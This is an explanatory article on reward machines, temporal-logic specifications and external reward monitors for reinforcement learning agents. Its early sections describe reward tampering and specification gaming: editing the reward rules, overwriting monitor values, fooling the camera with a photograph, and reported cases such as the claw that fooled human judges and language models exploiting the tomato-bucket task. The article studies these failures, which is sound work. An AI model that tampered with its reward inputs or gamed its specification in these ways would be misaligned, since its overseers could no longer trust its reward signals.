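# Whether externally held reward specifications resist tampering by learning agents

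## Reward machines, outside monitors and the kinds of tampering

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes a learning agent's reward from a sequence of detected events. Designers use it for tasks in which order matters, such as fetching a coffee before delivering it. Because the machine is a small, separate program, designers can run it outside the agent, where the agent has no permission to change it. This protects the program but may not protect what the designers meant by it, because an agent that acts in the world can often also affect the detectors that supply the events.

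### Rewards that need a memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩ of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by improving its policy to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the episode. The discount factor is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ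 = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps late adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Many ordinary instructions break this restriction. Suppose a warehouse agent must have a parcel inspected before shipping it, but the state records only where the agent and the parcel are. A parcel on the loading dock is then in the same state whether it came from the inspection bench or straight off the shelf, so r must give the same reward for shipping it in both cases. The designer could enlarge the state, for example by having the inspector stamp each parcel and adding the stamp to the record. A reward machine supplies the missing memory without the stamp. *RM-VLM* (2026), which grounds such machines in images, describes their states as external memory for tasks that depend on history.

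### The warehouse machine

The machine's input is a set of propositions, which are named events that are true or false at each step. The warehouse needs two, "inspected" and "shipped". A labelling function L takes the state before, the action and the state after, and returns the set of true propositions. It is written L : S × A × S → 2^P, where P is the set of propositions and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. In the warehouse, a camera over the inspection bench reports "inspected" and a scanner at the dock door reports "shipped". The trace is the sequence of reported sets over an episode.

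A reward machine over these propositions has a finite set U of machine states, an initial state u₀, a transition function δᵤ that gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest reported set, and a reward function δᵣ that gives the reward as a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the simple form. In their general form, the machine outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number. Recent definitions, such as the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), also mark one state as accepting, for success, and one as rejecting, for unrecoverable failure. In the warehouse these are "done" and "failed", and reaching either ends the episode.

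| Machine state | Reported as true | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not inspected | nothing | not inspected | 0 |
| not inspected | inspected only | inspected | 0 |
| not inspected | shipped, with or without inspected | failed | 0 |
| inspected | nothing, or inspected again | inspected | 0 |
| inspected | shipped, with or without inspected | done | 1 |

An agent that inspects the parcel before shipping it might produce the trace { }, {inspected}, { }, {shipped}. The machine starts in "not inspected", stays there for one step, moves to "inspected", stays there for one step and ends in "done", giving a reward of 1 on the last transition. An agent that skips the bench might produce { }, {shipped}. The machine stays in "not inspected" for one step and then moves to "failed", giving no reward. Taking the parcel to the bench afterwards would not help, because no transition leads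 out of "failed".

To learn from such a reward with standard algorithms, the designer pairs each environment state with a machine state. Taking action a in the pair ⟨s, u⟩ leads to ⟨s′, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In this product process, "on the dock, inspected" and "on the dock, not inspected" are different states, and the reward again depends only on the present. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy over the pairs earns the same expected return in this process as in the original task with the machine attached.

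The labelling function L is part of that transition rule. The product process records L's output, and the mathematics equates that output with what happened. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function, which real sensors and AI models rarely provide.

### Reading the machine and writing to it

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a way to show the agent the structure of its reward function. They argue that someone has to program the function anyway, so the agent may as well use its structure to learn faster. The machine can still be held outside the agent, because protection depends on write access, and an agent can read a rule it can't change. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) take the same view of rewards in general. They say an agent often knows a good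 deal about how its rewards are computed, but they always treat the computation as external to the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter at will.

An external specification turns this convention into an engineering requirement that the learner have no permitted way to write to the rules, the machine state or the reward output. The monitor is the running program that takes in the labels, updates the machine state and issues the reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) defines a reward monitor as a device that reads a trace and outputs one reward per time step, and builds its monitors from formulas in a version of LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences. The monitor and the learner need not represent the world in the same way. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo,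 Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the authority that imposes the specification has its own set of features, separate from the agent's.

### Four ways to earn the reward without the inspection

Suppose inspection is slow and the agent's training has led it to look for something quicker. It could edit the rules so that "shipped" moves the machine from "not inspected" to "done" and gives a reward of 1. It could instead overwrite the monitor's stored values, setting the machine state to "inspected" or the reward output to 1. Both are specification editing, and both require some way to write to the monitor's memory.

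The agent could also tamper with the monitor's input by holding a photograph of a parcel under inspection in front of the camera. The camera then outputs "inspected", the agent carries the parcel to the dock, and the trace is { }, {inspected}, { }, {shipped}, identical to the well-behaved one. The monitor gives a reward of 1, which is correct for the input it received. Discounting can make input tampering the policy with the higher return. If the real bench were far enough away to add eight steps to the honest route, that route would return 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, against 0.73 for the photograph.

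The agent could also have one parcel inspected and ship a different one. The camera and scanner readings would be correct and the monitor untouched, but the rule doesn't require the inspected parcel to be the one shipped. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward through a flaw in a specification that the monitor applies correctly. The designer fixes it by writing a better rule, such as one that ties both events to a single barcode.

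*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small versions of both gaming and input tampering. Each test environment is a small grid with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing round the track, although the hidden score counts only net progress round it. This is gaming rather than input tampering, because every detection is accurate. The tomato garden allows input tampering. The agent gets reward for each tomato that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes all of them look watered while they go on drying out.

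A case similar to the photograph occurred outside these purpose-built grids. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to depth. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested newer systems by rebuilding the grids, including the one with the bucket, as text for language models. They did not train the models on the grids or tell them the goal. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 when scored on how the tomatoes looked and 3.41 when scored on their actual state. An agent that stayed in the bucket would have come much nearer the estimated maximum of 55, so these scores suggest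 that the model benefited from the false reading only some of the time. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the four models tested, showed no gap between the two scores.

### Why authors draw the line differently

The literature uses inconsistent terms for these distinctions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes closest to the division above. It splits reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The paper's list of possible targets for tampering includes the code, the register that holds the reward, and the observation on which the reward depends. It also includes the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, which has no counterpart in a machine written by hand. The split is practical because gaming calls for a more accurate reward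 function, while tampering calls for sturdier software and hardware.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering into reward-function tampering and RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). Reward-function tampering is inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function, through its source code, its output or the feedback that trains it. Some authors call tampering with the code or output wireheading. RF-input tampering is inappropriate influence on the information that reaches the reward function. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

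The classification of input tampering varies from one work to the next. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe RF-input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a tampered input fools the reward function. Leike and colleagues classed the tomato bucket as reward gaming, but also equated it with the older delusion box problem, which Everitt and colleagues rename RF-input tampering. Other works use specification gaming as the umbrella term. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues apply it to any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended outcome, and they include tampering under it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likewise treats reward tampering as a worse form of specification gaming, but uses the term for a model changing its own training process, which is specification editing.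 *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading as three of six separate categories. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once deployed.

Victoria Krakovna is an author of the 2017 gridworlds paper, the 2020 essay, the 2021 tampering paper and *AI Finds A Way*, so these works hardly represent rival schools. *AI Finds A Way* treats reward hacking and specification gaming as one thing and calls the boundary between its own two subdivisions "necessarily fuzzy". Much of the variation in definitions probably comes from the works' different purposes. A catalogue of surprising failures can use one broad category, but an argument that an agent design has no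 incentive to tamper needs a definition narrow enough to reason from.

But it is also ambiguous where a specification ends. If the warehouse rule is "reward the agent when the camera has reported an inspection and the parcel then ships", the photograph satisfies it to the letter, and holding it up is gaming. If the rule is "reward the agent when the parcel has been inspected and then ships", the photograph violates it, and the agent has corrupted the camera. Everitt and colleagues resolve this by considering the designer's assumptions. They say an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter to the task, beyond the range of variation the designer intended. The definition has to mention the features that matter because a camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows the photograph. Classifying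 a behaviour therefore requires knowing what the designer assumed, as well as observing the behaviour.

How much an outside monitor helps depends more on how each kind of tampering works than on what it is called. Keeping the specification outside the agent protects it from editing only as long as the separation holds, and it may not. Krakovna and colleagues note that any specification has a physical form, such as a file on a computer, which an agent in the real world might reach. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep up indefinitely with more capable agents. Separation does nothing about specification gaming, because moving a bad rule to another computer does not fix it.

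Input tampering is harder to classify. In the textbook's scheme, a robot's sensing hardware belongs to the environment, on the same side of the boundary as the reward computation. But the agent's actions change the environment, and the warehouse camera is part of it. If the agent cannot write to any part of the monitor but can still choose what the camera sees, it is unclear how much of the designer's intention the monitor protects.

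## Writing an order of events as a reward machine

A designer can write a machine like the warehouse one row by row, but mistakes get harder to spot as the rules multiply. The usual alternative is to state the required order as a formula in temporal logic and have a program work out the rows. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a recipe that most work in the area follows with small variations. The designer chooses the propositions, writes a formula over them and translates it into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying the formula. The designer then attaches rewards and forms the product process, on which an ordinary learning algorithm can run. Even if the camera and the scanner are always right, several things can still go wrong.

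### From a sentence to a formula

The choice of propositions limits what any rule can express. If the only propositions are "inspected" and "shipped", no rule can require that the two events concern the same parcel.

LTLf combines propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to other steps of the trace. De Giacomo and colleagues take "next" and "until" as basic and define the rest from them. In the notation of Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, the main operators are:

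- X φ, "next φ", holds at step t if there is a step t + 1 and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at step t if ψ holds at some step j, with j equal to t or later, and φ holds at every step from t up to but not including j.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is short for "true until φ". It holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ. It holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

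A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. At the last step, X φ ("next φ") is false for every φ because there is no next step, so "not next φ" is true there and "next not φ" is false. For "until" to hold, the event on its right has to happen, and the condition on its left no longer has to hold at the step when it does.

The warehouse rule is to inspect before shipping, and to ship:

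(¬shipped U (inspected ∧ ¬shipped)) ∧ F shipped

The part before the last ∧ requires the parcel to be inspected at some step and not shipped at that step or any earlier one. F shipped requires the parcel to be shipped eventually, which can then only happen after the inspection. Without F shipped, an agent could satisfy the rule by inspecting the parcel and never shipping it.

### From the formula to a table

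One way to translate the formula is to rewrite it after each reported set of events, keeping only what still has to come true. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call this formula progression in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and prove that it gives the right verdicts, provided the program also simplifies the formula as it goes. Each distinct remaining formula becomes a machine state.

The warehouse machine starts with the whole formula. In this state, an empty set leaves the formula unchanged. The set {inspected} satisfies the "until" part, so only F shipped remains. Any set containing "shipped" makes the "until" part false for good, so the remainder is "false". Once only F shipped remains, any set containing "shipped" turns it into "true". The machine has four states, one for each remainder. In the table below, each column is a set the detectors might report, and the reward is 0 unless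 shown.

| Machine state | Still to be satisfied | { } | {inspected} | {shipped} | {inspected, shipped} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not inspected | the whole formula | not inspected | inspected | failed | failed |
| inspected | F shipped | inspected | inspected | done, reward 1 | done, reward 1 |
| done | true | done | done | done | done |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed | failed |

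This is the handwritten machine again, with two extra rows for an episode that continues after "done" or "failed".

The last column covers steps in which the detectors report both events. A set has no order, so if each step lasts a minute, {inspected, shipped} could describe a parcel that was shipped before it was inspected. The formula sends the machine to "failed" in that case because it requires a step with an inspection and no shipment.

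The simpler formula (¬shipped U inspected) ∧ F shipped allows shipping in the same step as inspection, because "until" does not require ¬shipped at the step when inspected becomes true. A designer might well have written this version, which sounds closer to "no shipping until inspection". If the first report is {inspected, shipped}, both parts of the formula are satisfied in that step, and the machine moves to "done" and gives a reward of 1. The two formulas' tables differ in one of sixteen cells, and a test that never produces both events in the same step would not reveal the difference.

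Adalat and Belardinelli illustrate their monitors with the formula ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which would have the same weakness as a warehouse rule. F ("eventually") includes the present, so a step that reports a and b together satisfies the formula. The formula also allows b to occur before a. Designers who write reward machines by hand also have to decide how to handle such cases. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot earns its reward for delivering coffee only if it breaks no decoration in the same step.

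### What the product process preserves

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 on the transition into "done". This reward is Markovian in the product process because histories that lead to the same machine state leave the same part of the order to satisfy, so the same continuations complete it.

De Giacomo and colleagues build on a theorem showing that the original task and the product process also have matching returns when rewards are attached to LTLf formulas. To use a product policy in the warehouse, a program runs the automaton alongside the agent and looks up the action for the current pair of warehouse and automaton states. An ordinary discounted decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, so an optimal warehouse agent needs to know only where things are and which of the four states the machine is in.

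The theorem guarantees that the policies optimal for the reward as attached are preserved, but these may not be the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one route always ends in a correct shipment after eleven steps, and a riskier route ends in one after three steps, nine times out of ten. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is about 0.31 for the reliable route and 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66 for the risky one. If γ is 1 and the machine gives a reward of 1 only once, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so the reliable route has the higher return. Choosing different rewards cannot always fix this. Alur and colleagues prove that some formulas of LTL, the version of the logic for infinite traces, have no discounted reward machine that preserves optimal policies for all transition probabilities, if the environment itself is not modified.

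Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two laboratories. A device at one door may destroy the robot, but disabling the device opens a shorter route, which lets the robot earn rewards more often. If the risk is low enough, the policy with the highest expected reward tries the door, while the policy most likely to complete the task takes the longer route. To fix this, they let the agent earn rewards by making promises about its future behaviour, and a broken promise overrides everything it has earned.

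The automaton can also be very large. De Giacomo and colleagues note that its size may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, with one exponential coming from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other from making that automaton deterministic. For scale, 2^(2^n) passes four billion at n = 5. The warehouse formula, with ten symbols, needs only four states, so the worst case is a poor guide to simple orderings. But Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, say that the translation typically produces large automata that can obscure the original task. They write the machine by hand and use logic only to define its events. One of the main attractions of an outside specification is that a person can read it and see what it rewards, which is harder when the automaton is large.

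### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

LTLf treats a finite trace as complete. LTL uses the same operators, but the same formula can mean something different on an infinite trace. G F inspected requires inspections to keep happening forever on an infinite trace, but requires only an inspection at the last step on a finite one, since that inspection lies at or after every step.

Adalat and Belardinelli choose finite traces because training episodes end. Amjad and colleagues argue for keeping the infinite reading when monitoring a system that keeps running, because the monitor has seen only the beginning of the system's behaviour. They use a version of the logic with three outcomes. A prefix is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and otherwise gets no verdict. In the warehouse, "done" means true, "failed" means false, and the other two states give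 no verdict.

Whether the monitor ever reaches a verdict depends on the kind of property. A finite prefix can expose any violation of a safety property, such as "nothing ships uninspected", and can confirm any success of a guarantee property, such as "something eventually ships". The latter is also a liveness property, meaning that no finite prefix can refute it. The warehouse rule bans uninspected shipping and also requires a shipment. An agent that ships too early fails immediately, but one that waits forever also breaks the rule, and the monitor never reaches a verdict on it.

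Some formulas never get a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example G(request → F acknowledgement), which requires that an acknowledgement eventually follow every request. After any finite sequence of events, endless acknowledgements would still satisfy the formula and endless unanswered requests would still violate it. A monitor that gives reward only on a definite verdict would therefore never reward this rule. Ending the episode completes the trace and allows a verdict, but the designer then has to choose a deadline that the original rule didn't contain.

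Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas separately. After a violation, their monitor outputs a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the trace, so the agent cannot earn positive reward again in that trace.

### What a learner can be guaranteed to learn

Deadlines also matter for learning. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner meets it if, for any ε and δ the designer chooses, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ after a limited number of samples. That number may grow with the size of the environment and the precision demanded, but must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

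*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. Alur and colleagues independently prove a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties in general or for goals of the form "eventually reach this state".

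The proof by Yang and colleagues uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. In a warehouse version, a parcel sits at a fork between two unmarked conveyor belts, one leading to an inspection bench and the other to an incinerator. At each step the agent picks a belt, which moves with probability p and otherwise stays still. The best policy is to pick the bench belt every time, which eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the agent can't learn which belt is which until one moves. The chance of seeing a belt move within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, that means 161 samples if p is 0.01 and 1,609 if p is 0.001. Because p can be smaller still, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

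With a deadline of H steps, the bench belt succeeds with probability at most Hp. If p is so small that the learner has not seen any movement, picking the wrong belt reduces the expected reward very little, so the guarantee holds again.

When Yang and colleagues ran the algorithms available in 2021 on their two-environment example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee that does hold. Its algorithm runs in stages, reducing an assumed lower bound on the smallest transition probability from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, and tightening ε and δ at the same rate. Eventually the assumed bound is low enough for a PAC guarantee to apply, and ε is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The permitted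 failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy the algorithm produces from some stage onwards is optimal. That stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so an observer can't tell from the stage count alone whether the algorithm has reached it.

Writing the rule in LTLf does not by itself avoid the difficulty. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that an LTLf goal amounts to reaching an accepting state, which could take arbitrarily long without a limit on episode length. Finitary formulas express both a safety and a guarantee property. Amjad and colleagues show that these are also the properties on which a monitor always reaches a verdict, so a fixed deadline helps both the monitor and the learner. The theorems limit what a designer can promise about the trained agent, but the monitor applies the rule correctly whether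 or not the agent learns to follow it.

### Rules that need more than true and false

A finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe, which rules out counting how many times an agent has reached a state. With extra states, the warehouse machine could check that an agent ships as many parcels as it has inspected if there were never more than three, but not if the number had no limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. In its example, the agent must see the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A. One counter and two non-terminal states are enough. Counters shorten the machine's description, but the product process still has to include the counter's value. If the counter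 can reach 100, the number of state combinations can grow about a hundredfold.

Other extensions change what counts as an event. In the first-order logic used by Olivieri and colleagues, a proposition can be a statement about numbers and records. Their warehouse example requires the robot to be within a given distance of an object whose identifier is H123 and whose weight is below 10. Using the same identifier in the inspection and shipping conditions would serve the same purpose as the shared barcode. A general-purpose solver checks the conditions, so the designer need not program a separate detector for each. This makes more of the rule visible in the specification, although something must still supply the position, identifier and weight. The full logic allows statements that no program can always decide, so Olivieri and colleagues restrict it to a part that translates into automata.

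Adalat and Belardinelli replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, while "eventually" takes the highest value over the trace and "always" the lowest. A parcel with six of its ten seals checked could count as 0.6 inspected, so the agent gets some reward before the whole task is complete. In their experiments, monitors built this way did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments. They prove that the number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula, because numerical registers store the highest and lowest values so far. Those registers carry history too, so a reward that depends on them is Markovian only if the state includes them.

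Signal temporal logic adds real-valued measurements and time limits, such as "ship within ten minutes of inspection". Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, translate the full logic into machines with a clock, whose readings become part of the state. They prove that any policy earning the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1, but not that such a policy exists or that training will find one. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use formulas from the same logic to detect events for handwritten machines, which they tested on unlocking a door in a grid, balancing a pole and driving on a motorway.

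### Wrong rules with perfect detectors

A more expressive language lets a designer write a better rule, but the designer still has to work out which rule to write. Two common mistakes lead to gaming even if every detection is accurate and the agent never touches the monitor.

One is a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. In the scheme of De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent receives the reward at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. The warehouse formula stays true once the parcel has shipped, so if the episode continued, the agent could stand still and receive 1 at each step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total would be about 7.3, against 0.73 for a single reward. De Giacomo and colleagues provide a proposition, "Done", which marks the end of the task and allows a formula to give the reward only then. Toro Icarte and colleagues use terminal states, after which the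 machine gives no reward.

Suppose the designer instead sends the machine back to "not inspected" after each shipment, so the agent can move on to the next parcel. The agent could then carry the same parcel in through another door, and inspect and ship it again. If each round takes four steps, this gives a return of about 2.1. Every inspection and shipment really happened, as did every pass over the arrow tile in the boat race. Rewarding each barcode only once would prevent this, but the designer has to think of it, and the machine or its detectors then have to record which parcels have already earned a reward.

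The other mistake is a rule that an agent can satisfy by preventing its trigger. Suppose the warehouse must inspect every parcel that arrives, written G(arrived → F inspected), the same form as the request and acknowledgement rule. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a trace with no arrivals satisfies the formula. If the agent controls the loading bay door, it can keep it shut and earn the reward without inspecting anything. The ban on uninspected shipping has the same weakness if it is the only rule, since an agent can obey it by shipping nothing.

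Covering the arrival sensor would produce the same empty trace, but that would be input tampering, because parcels would arrive unreported. With the door shut, the report of no arrivals is true. The designer could add F arrived to require at least one arrival, but the agent would then fail on any day without a lorry.

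## Keeping the specification outside the learner

After settling on a rule, the designer has to decide where it runs and how much of it the learner can read. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner the whole reward machine, because knowing the rule helps it learn faster. De Giacomo and colleagues give the rule to a separate authority that has its own sensors and sends the learner only a reward and the current machine state.

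### Learning from a machine the agent can read

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, q(s, u, a), of the expected return from taking action a in environment state s and machine state u. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate partway towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. An algorithm that has no access to the rules makes one such update per step.

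Suppose the warehouse agent ships an uninspected parcel. The machine moves to "failed", and the algorithm learns that shipping earns nothing in the state "not inspected". But the machine's table also shows that the same shipment would have earned 1 if the machine had been in "inspected". An agent with access to the table can learn both facts from one shipment. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the second kind of lesson a counterfactual experience. For every machine state ū, their program looks up the next state, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward, and passes them to the algorithm as if they had happened. They prove that Q-learning, the standard table-based reinforcement learning algorithm, still converges to an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on the environment behaving the same way whatever state the machine is in.

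Automated reward shaping uses the machine to give the agent some reward before it finishes the task. The program computes v(u), the best return the agent could get from machine state u if it could choose which events occur. In the warehouse at γ = 0.9, v is 1 in "inspected", 0.9 in "not inspected" and 0 once the episode ends. The program then adds v(u) − γv(u′) to the reward on each transition from u to u′. The agent now receives 0.09 for each step it stays in "not inspected", 0.1 for each step it stays in "inspected", and 2 for a correct shipment.

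The best policy is still to inspect and then ship, even though an uninspected shipment now earns 0.9. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for 0.9, so every policy's return rises by exactly that amount and the policies keep their order. This holds even for an agent that does nothing forever, which collects 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + …, or 0.9 in total.

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on grid worlds and on a simulated running robot with six joints. One task rewarded the robot for each lap between two points. With counterfactual updates, the robot averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training, while the same algorithm without them did no better than a random policy after 30 million steps. The updates were much less reliable on a straight run past five markers, where the robot could not earn the reward from any machine state until it reached the last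 marker. Shaping sped up learning in the grids but not in the tasks with continuous positions and speeds.

Only the counterfactual updates require the learner to have information about other machine states. Shaping depends on the machine alone, so an outside monitor can compute the shaped reward and send it to a learner that has never had access to the rules.

### A restraining bolt with its own sensors

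The restraining bolt is named after a device in *Star Wars* that owners fit to droids to limit what the droids do. In *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), by De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, the bolt is a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward, together with sensors for the propositions in those formulas. The agent has different sensors, whose features can be low-level, such as coordinates, while the bolt's features are symbolic.

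In the warehouse, the agent's features, s, are its own location and the parcel's. The camera and scanner belong to the bolt, and their readings, ℓ, are the propositions "inspected" and "shipped". Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action a from its own features s and the machine state u that the bolt last sent.
2. The world changes. The agent's sensors read the new features s′, and the bolt's sensors read ℓ′.
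3. The bolt moves its automaton to u′ = δᵤ(u, ℓ′) and works out the reward r.
4. The bolt sends u′ and r to the agent, which adds r to any reward R(s, a, s′) from its own task and updates its policy.

The readings ℓ′ stay inside the bolt. The agent doesn't need to know what the automaton states mean, because it can treat them as arbitrary numbers and learn which actions earn reward under each one. With several formulas, the bolt sends the agent the state of each automaton.

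The bolt needs no model of the agent or the warehouse, but its designer has to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are. Suppose the agent's own reward is 1 for any shipment, and the bolt adds r if the agent takes the honest route. With the route lengths and discounting of the photograph example, skipping the bench is worth about 0.73 and the honest route about 0.31 × (1 + r), so the agent prefers the honest route only if r is more than about 1.3. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this scale is important but don't cover it in their paper.

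### Why the agent can do without the hidden readings

The main theorem is that learning under a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over pairs ⟨u, s⟩, where u is the machine state and s is the agent's own features. If the theorem holds, a standard algorithm can learn an optimal policy without receiving ℓ, and nobody has to work out how the agent's features relate to the bolt's.

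The proof starts from the full process, whose states also contain the bolt's readings. The value of a policy there, V(u, s, ℓ), is its expected return from that state. It satisfies the usual recursive equation:

V(u, s, ℓ) = Σ P(u′, s′, ℓ′ | u, s, ℓ, a) × [reward + γV(u′, s′, ℓ′)]

The sum covers every possible next state. The reward in the brackets depends on the machine states, the agent's features and the action, so ℓ does not affect it directly. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that the next machine state u′ can be calculated from u and ℓ′ without the old readings ℓ, so they replace P(u′, s′, ℓ′ | u, s, ℓ, a) with P(u′, s′, ℓ′ | u, s, a). The right-hand side then no longer contains ℓ, so V cannot depend on it. Summing over ℓ′ leaves an ordinary equation for V(u, s).

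The replacement needs a further assumption, because old readings that are unnecessary for calculating u′ from ℓ′ may still help to predict s′ and ℓ′. Suppose the warehouse has an east bench and a west bench, and each day an inspector works at only one of them. The bolt's sensors register which bench it is, but the agent's do not. The path between the benches runs through a junction. An agent that tries the east bench on the wrong day returns to the junction with the machine still in "not inspected", which is the same pair as before. A policy that assigns one action to each pair therefore keeps sending it east. An agent that remembered its first attempt would go west and succeed.

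The theorem therefore holds when the machine state and the agent's features together contain all the information in the hidden readings that helps predict the future. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid the problem because their labelling function uses only the environment states and action that the agent already has. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024) reuses the original argument, so its version needs the same assumption. Even where the theorem holds, "optimal" means optimal for whatever the bolt's sensors report.

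### Breakout, coloured cells and a cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tried the construction on three simulated tasks in 2018. In each task, the agent learned with n-step Sarsa, a standard algorithm, using shaped rewards from the restraining bolt.

The first was the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The agent could observe the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt could observe which bricks remained, and its rule required the agent to finish clearing each column before any column to the right. One agent, which could move the paddle and fire at the bricks, trained for five minutes on a 4-by-6 layout. Another, which could only move the paddle, trained for an hour on a 4-by-5 layout. Both learned to clear the columns in order, but they used different policies.

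Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5-by-7 grid, with three cells in each of seven colours, and beeps to announce each visit. The agent sensed only its position and heading, while the bolt detected the colour of the cell and whether the robot had just beeped. One rule required the robot to visit two cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order, and the other required all three. A robot that could move in any direction learned the two-cell rule in three minutes, making all 14 visits. A robot that had to turn before moving learned the three-cell rule in an hour, making all 21.

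At the simulated cocktail party, a service robot earned its own reward for delivering any item to anyone. The bolt required it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Only the bolt had information on who the guests were, their ages and what they had already received. With two guests and four deliveries to make, the robot took about a minute of simulation to learn a policy that satisfied these requirements.

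These results show that an agent can learn to follow a rule about things it cannot observe. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it learns, because De Giacomo and colleagues set each time limit long enough for the agent to find a policy that satisfied the rule. The tasks also differ in how well they fit the theorem. In Breakout, the remaining bricks determine where the ball bounces, but neither the agent's features nor the machine state fully records them, so the theorem doesn't explain why the agents still learned the rule.

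The party may have worked because the guests sat in fixed, known places. If the same guest always has the same chair, the robot can learn not to serve alcohol at that chair without having any information about ages. If guests swapped seats between episodes, the robot could not identify the minor before serving a drink, even though the bolt would have that information.

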